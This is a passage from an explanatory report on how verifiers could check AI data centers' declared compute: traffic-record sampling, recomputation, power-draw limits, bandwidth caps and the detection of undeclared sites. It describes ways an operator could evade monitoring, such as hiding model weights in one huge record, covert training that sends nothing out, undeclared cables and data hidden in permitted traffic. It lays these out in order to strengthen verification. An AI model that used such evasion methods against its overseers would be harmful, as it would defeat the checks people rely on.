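In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1 percent. The total amount of traffic doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger data center doesn't need more checks. The table shows how many checks give a 95 percent chance of detection.

| Share of false records | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
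| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

If 90 percent of an operator's traffic were filler disguised as answers, the operator would have a 10 percent chance of passing one check and a 1 percent chance of passing two. At the request lengths in the one-year trace and DeepSeek's speeds, an eight-GPU server could do 3,200 reruns in about six minutes.

The verifier should select records with probability proportional to their size. Otherwise an operator could hide a stolen or secretly trained model in one enormous record among billions of ordinary ones. A 6 TB model would be about 0.17 percent of a day's traffic at 40 GB per second, and 3,200 checks weighted by size would have a more than 99 percent chance of finding part of it.

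Recomputation shows that the recorded answers are real, but a training run that sends nothing out leaves no record. Cankaya and colleagues say their device would stop an operator from getting the results of hidden work out of the building, but would not stop the work itself. The records still improve the estimate of explained compute because the verifier now knows which model answered, how many tokens it wrote and how the service packaged them, though the remaining chips may be idle or training.

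Power readings could help with those chips, especially when the verifier can rerun work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computing a verifier can't rule out from the power draw of A100 GPUs. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the declared capacity, so the readings set no useful limit. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. When the verifier could rerun the declared work under the observed conditions and other restrictions applied, the figure fell to 5.9 percent at best.

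A data center with 100,000 H100s could finish the run of 10^26 operations in about four months at 41 percent, or two and a half years at 5.9 percent. These estimates assume that the result for A100s carries over to newer chips, which Kimpson and colleagues did not measure.

### Answers that don't reproduce exactly

Running the same prompt through the same model can produce a different answer. Chips round numbers at each step, and the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software and the other requests the chip is handling. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer changes too.

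The verifier therefore has to allow for some mismatches, which weakens the sampling argument. Suppose one honest answer in 1,000 fails to match. Then 3,200 checks produce about three failures at an honest data center and about six at one that falsifies another 0.1 percent of its records. Chance alone could account for that difference. With 100,000 checks, the verifier would expect about 100 failures at the honest data center and 200 at the other, a large enough difference to tell them apart.

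A better solution is to make the answers reproducible. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that many inference programs already produce identical results when the hardware, software and batch of requests are the same. An operator could record these conditions, along with the random numbers used to choose tokens, and the verifier could recreate them. In 2026, DeepSeek released software that gives the same result for a request regardless of the other requests in the batch, apparently with little loss of speed.

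The record must also be reproducible. The same answer can be split into packets in different ways and sent with different headers, and each version has a different hash. Amodo Design calls the choice of exactly what to hash the most important open question. Operators could avoid the issue by storing the traffic as it was sent, which is possible at the edge because the volumes are small.

### Keeping prompts and weights confidential

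The verifier receives only hashes, which reveal nothing useful about the text. Confidentiality becomes difficult to protect when someone has to rerun a request, because this requires both the customer's prompt and the operator's model. The operator won't give these to a rival state, and the verifier won't accept a result from the operator's own machines.

Most proposals solve this with a cluster that both sides trust. It would receive the data and the weights, run the check and report only whether the answer matched. Nobody has shown that two rival states could build such a cluster. Ansari says the related idea of checking training logs on a neutral cluster still needs research and development. Lucid Computing's design never needs weights or readable user data, which Lucid considers its most important advantage.

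Cryptography might one day replace the trusted cluster. A zero-knowledge proof is a certificate that a computation was done correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters takes close to 15 minutes. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

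The amount of computation needed for proofs may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company's unreviewed claim that it can prove 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. At that speed, a single GPU could prove 3,200 average answers in about seven hours. But frontier models are far larger, and the proof would have to cover the same weights that the operator used to serve its customers.

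### Undeclared links

Caps and records work only if the verifier knows about every link the operator has. One undeclared 400 Gb/s cable between two pods could carry 400 times as much traffic as Lucid Computing's cap allows. Inspectors have to examine the building when they install the equipment and make sure nobody adds a cable afterward. Lucid suggests cameras, specially built server enclosures, surprise inspections and a search of the GPU machines for wireless parts.

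Traffic records need equipment only on the fibers that leave the building, but bandwidth caps need it at the boundary of every pod, and a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have almost 1,400 pods of 72 GPUs each. The cap also has to cover the slow network that technicians use for maintenance, because that network crosses pod boundaries too. Even if every known link were controlled, an operator could still hide small amounts of information in permitted traffic or send it by some other physical route.

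Neither method covers data centers that the operator hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

### Passive reading, caps and recomputation compared

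The three methods differ more in the access they need than in the price of their equipment.

| | Passive reading | Bandwidth cap | Traffic records with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | How much data crossed the edge, and therefore whether there was too little for the declared service | That pods couldn't exchange enough data for the kinds of training the cap was designed to block | That sampled outgoing data came from the declared model and inputs |
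| Access it needs | Meters on all external links | Inspection of every pod and control of its links, but no code, weights or user data | Taps on all external links, stored traffic, and weights and prompts inside a trusted cluster |
| Cost | Less than 0.01% of the facility | A few weeks of work for simple software; an unpriced redesign of the network for Lucid's version | Less than 0.01% of the facility for taps, perhaps up to 0.6% for a year of storage, and an unknown amount for the trusted cluster |
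| Readiness | Meters exist, but their value as a classifier is untested | Tested on four GPUs with software the operator controls | Hashing tested on the bench; the full device and the trusted cluster still to be built |

An agreement could introduce bandwidth caps, traffic records and recomputation in stages. Lucid Computing presents its cap as a first phase that states could deploy while engineers work on recomputation. The cap would slow the largest covert runs from the start, and the operator could begin storing hashed traffic during this phase. Once a trusted cluster existed, the verifier could check those older records too, so an operator that sent filler during the first phase would risk being discovered years later.
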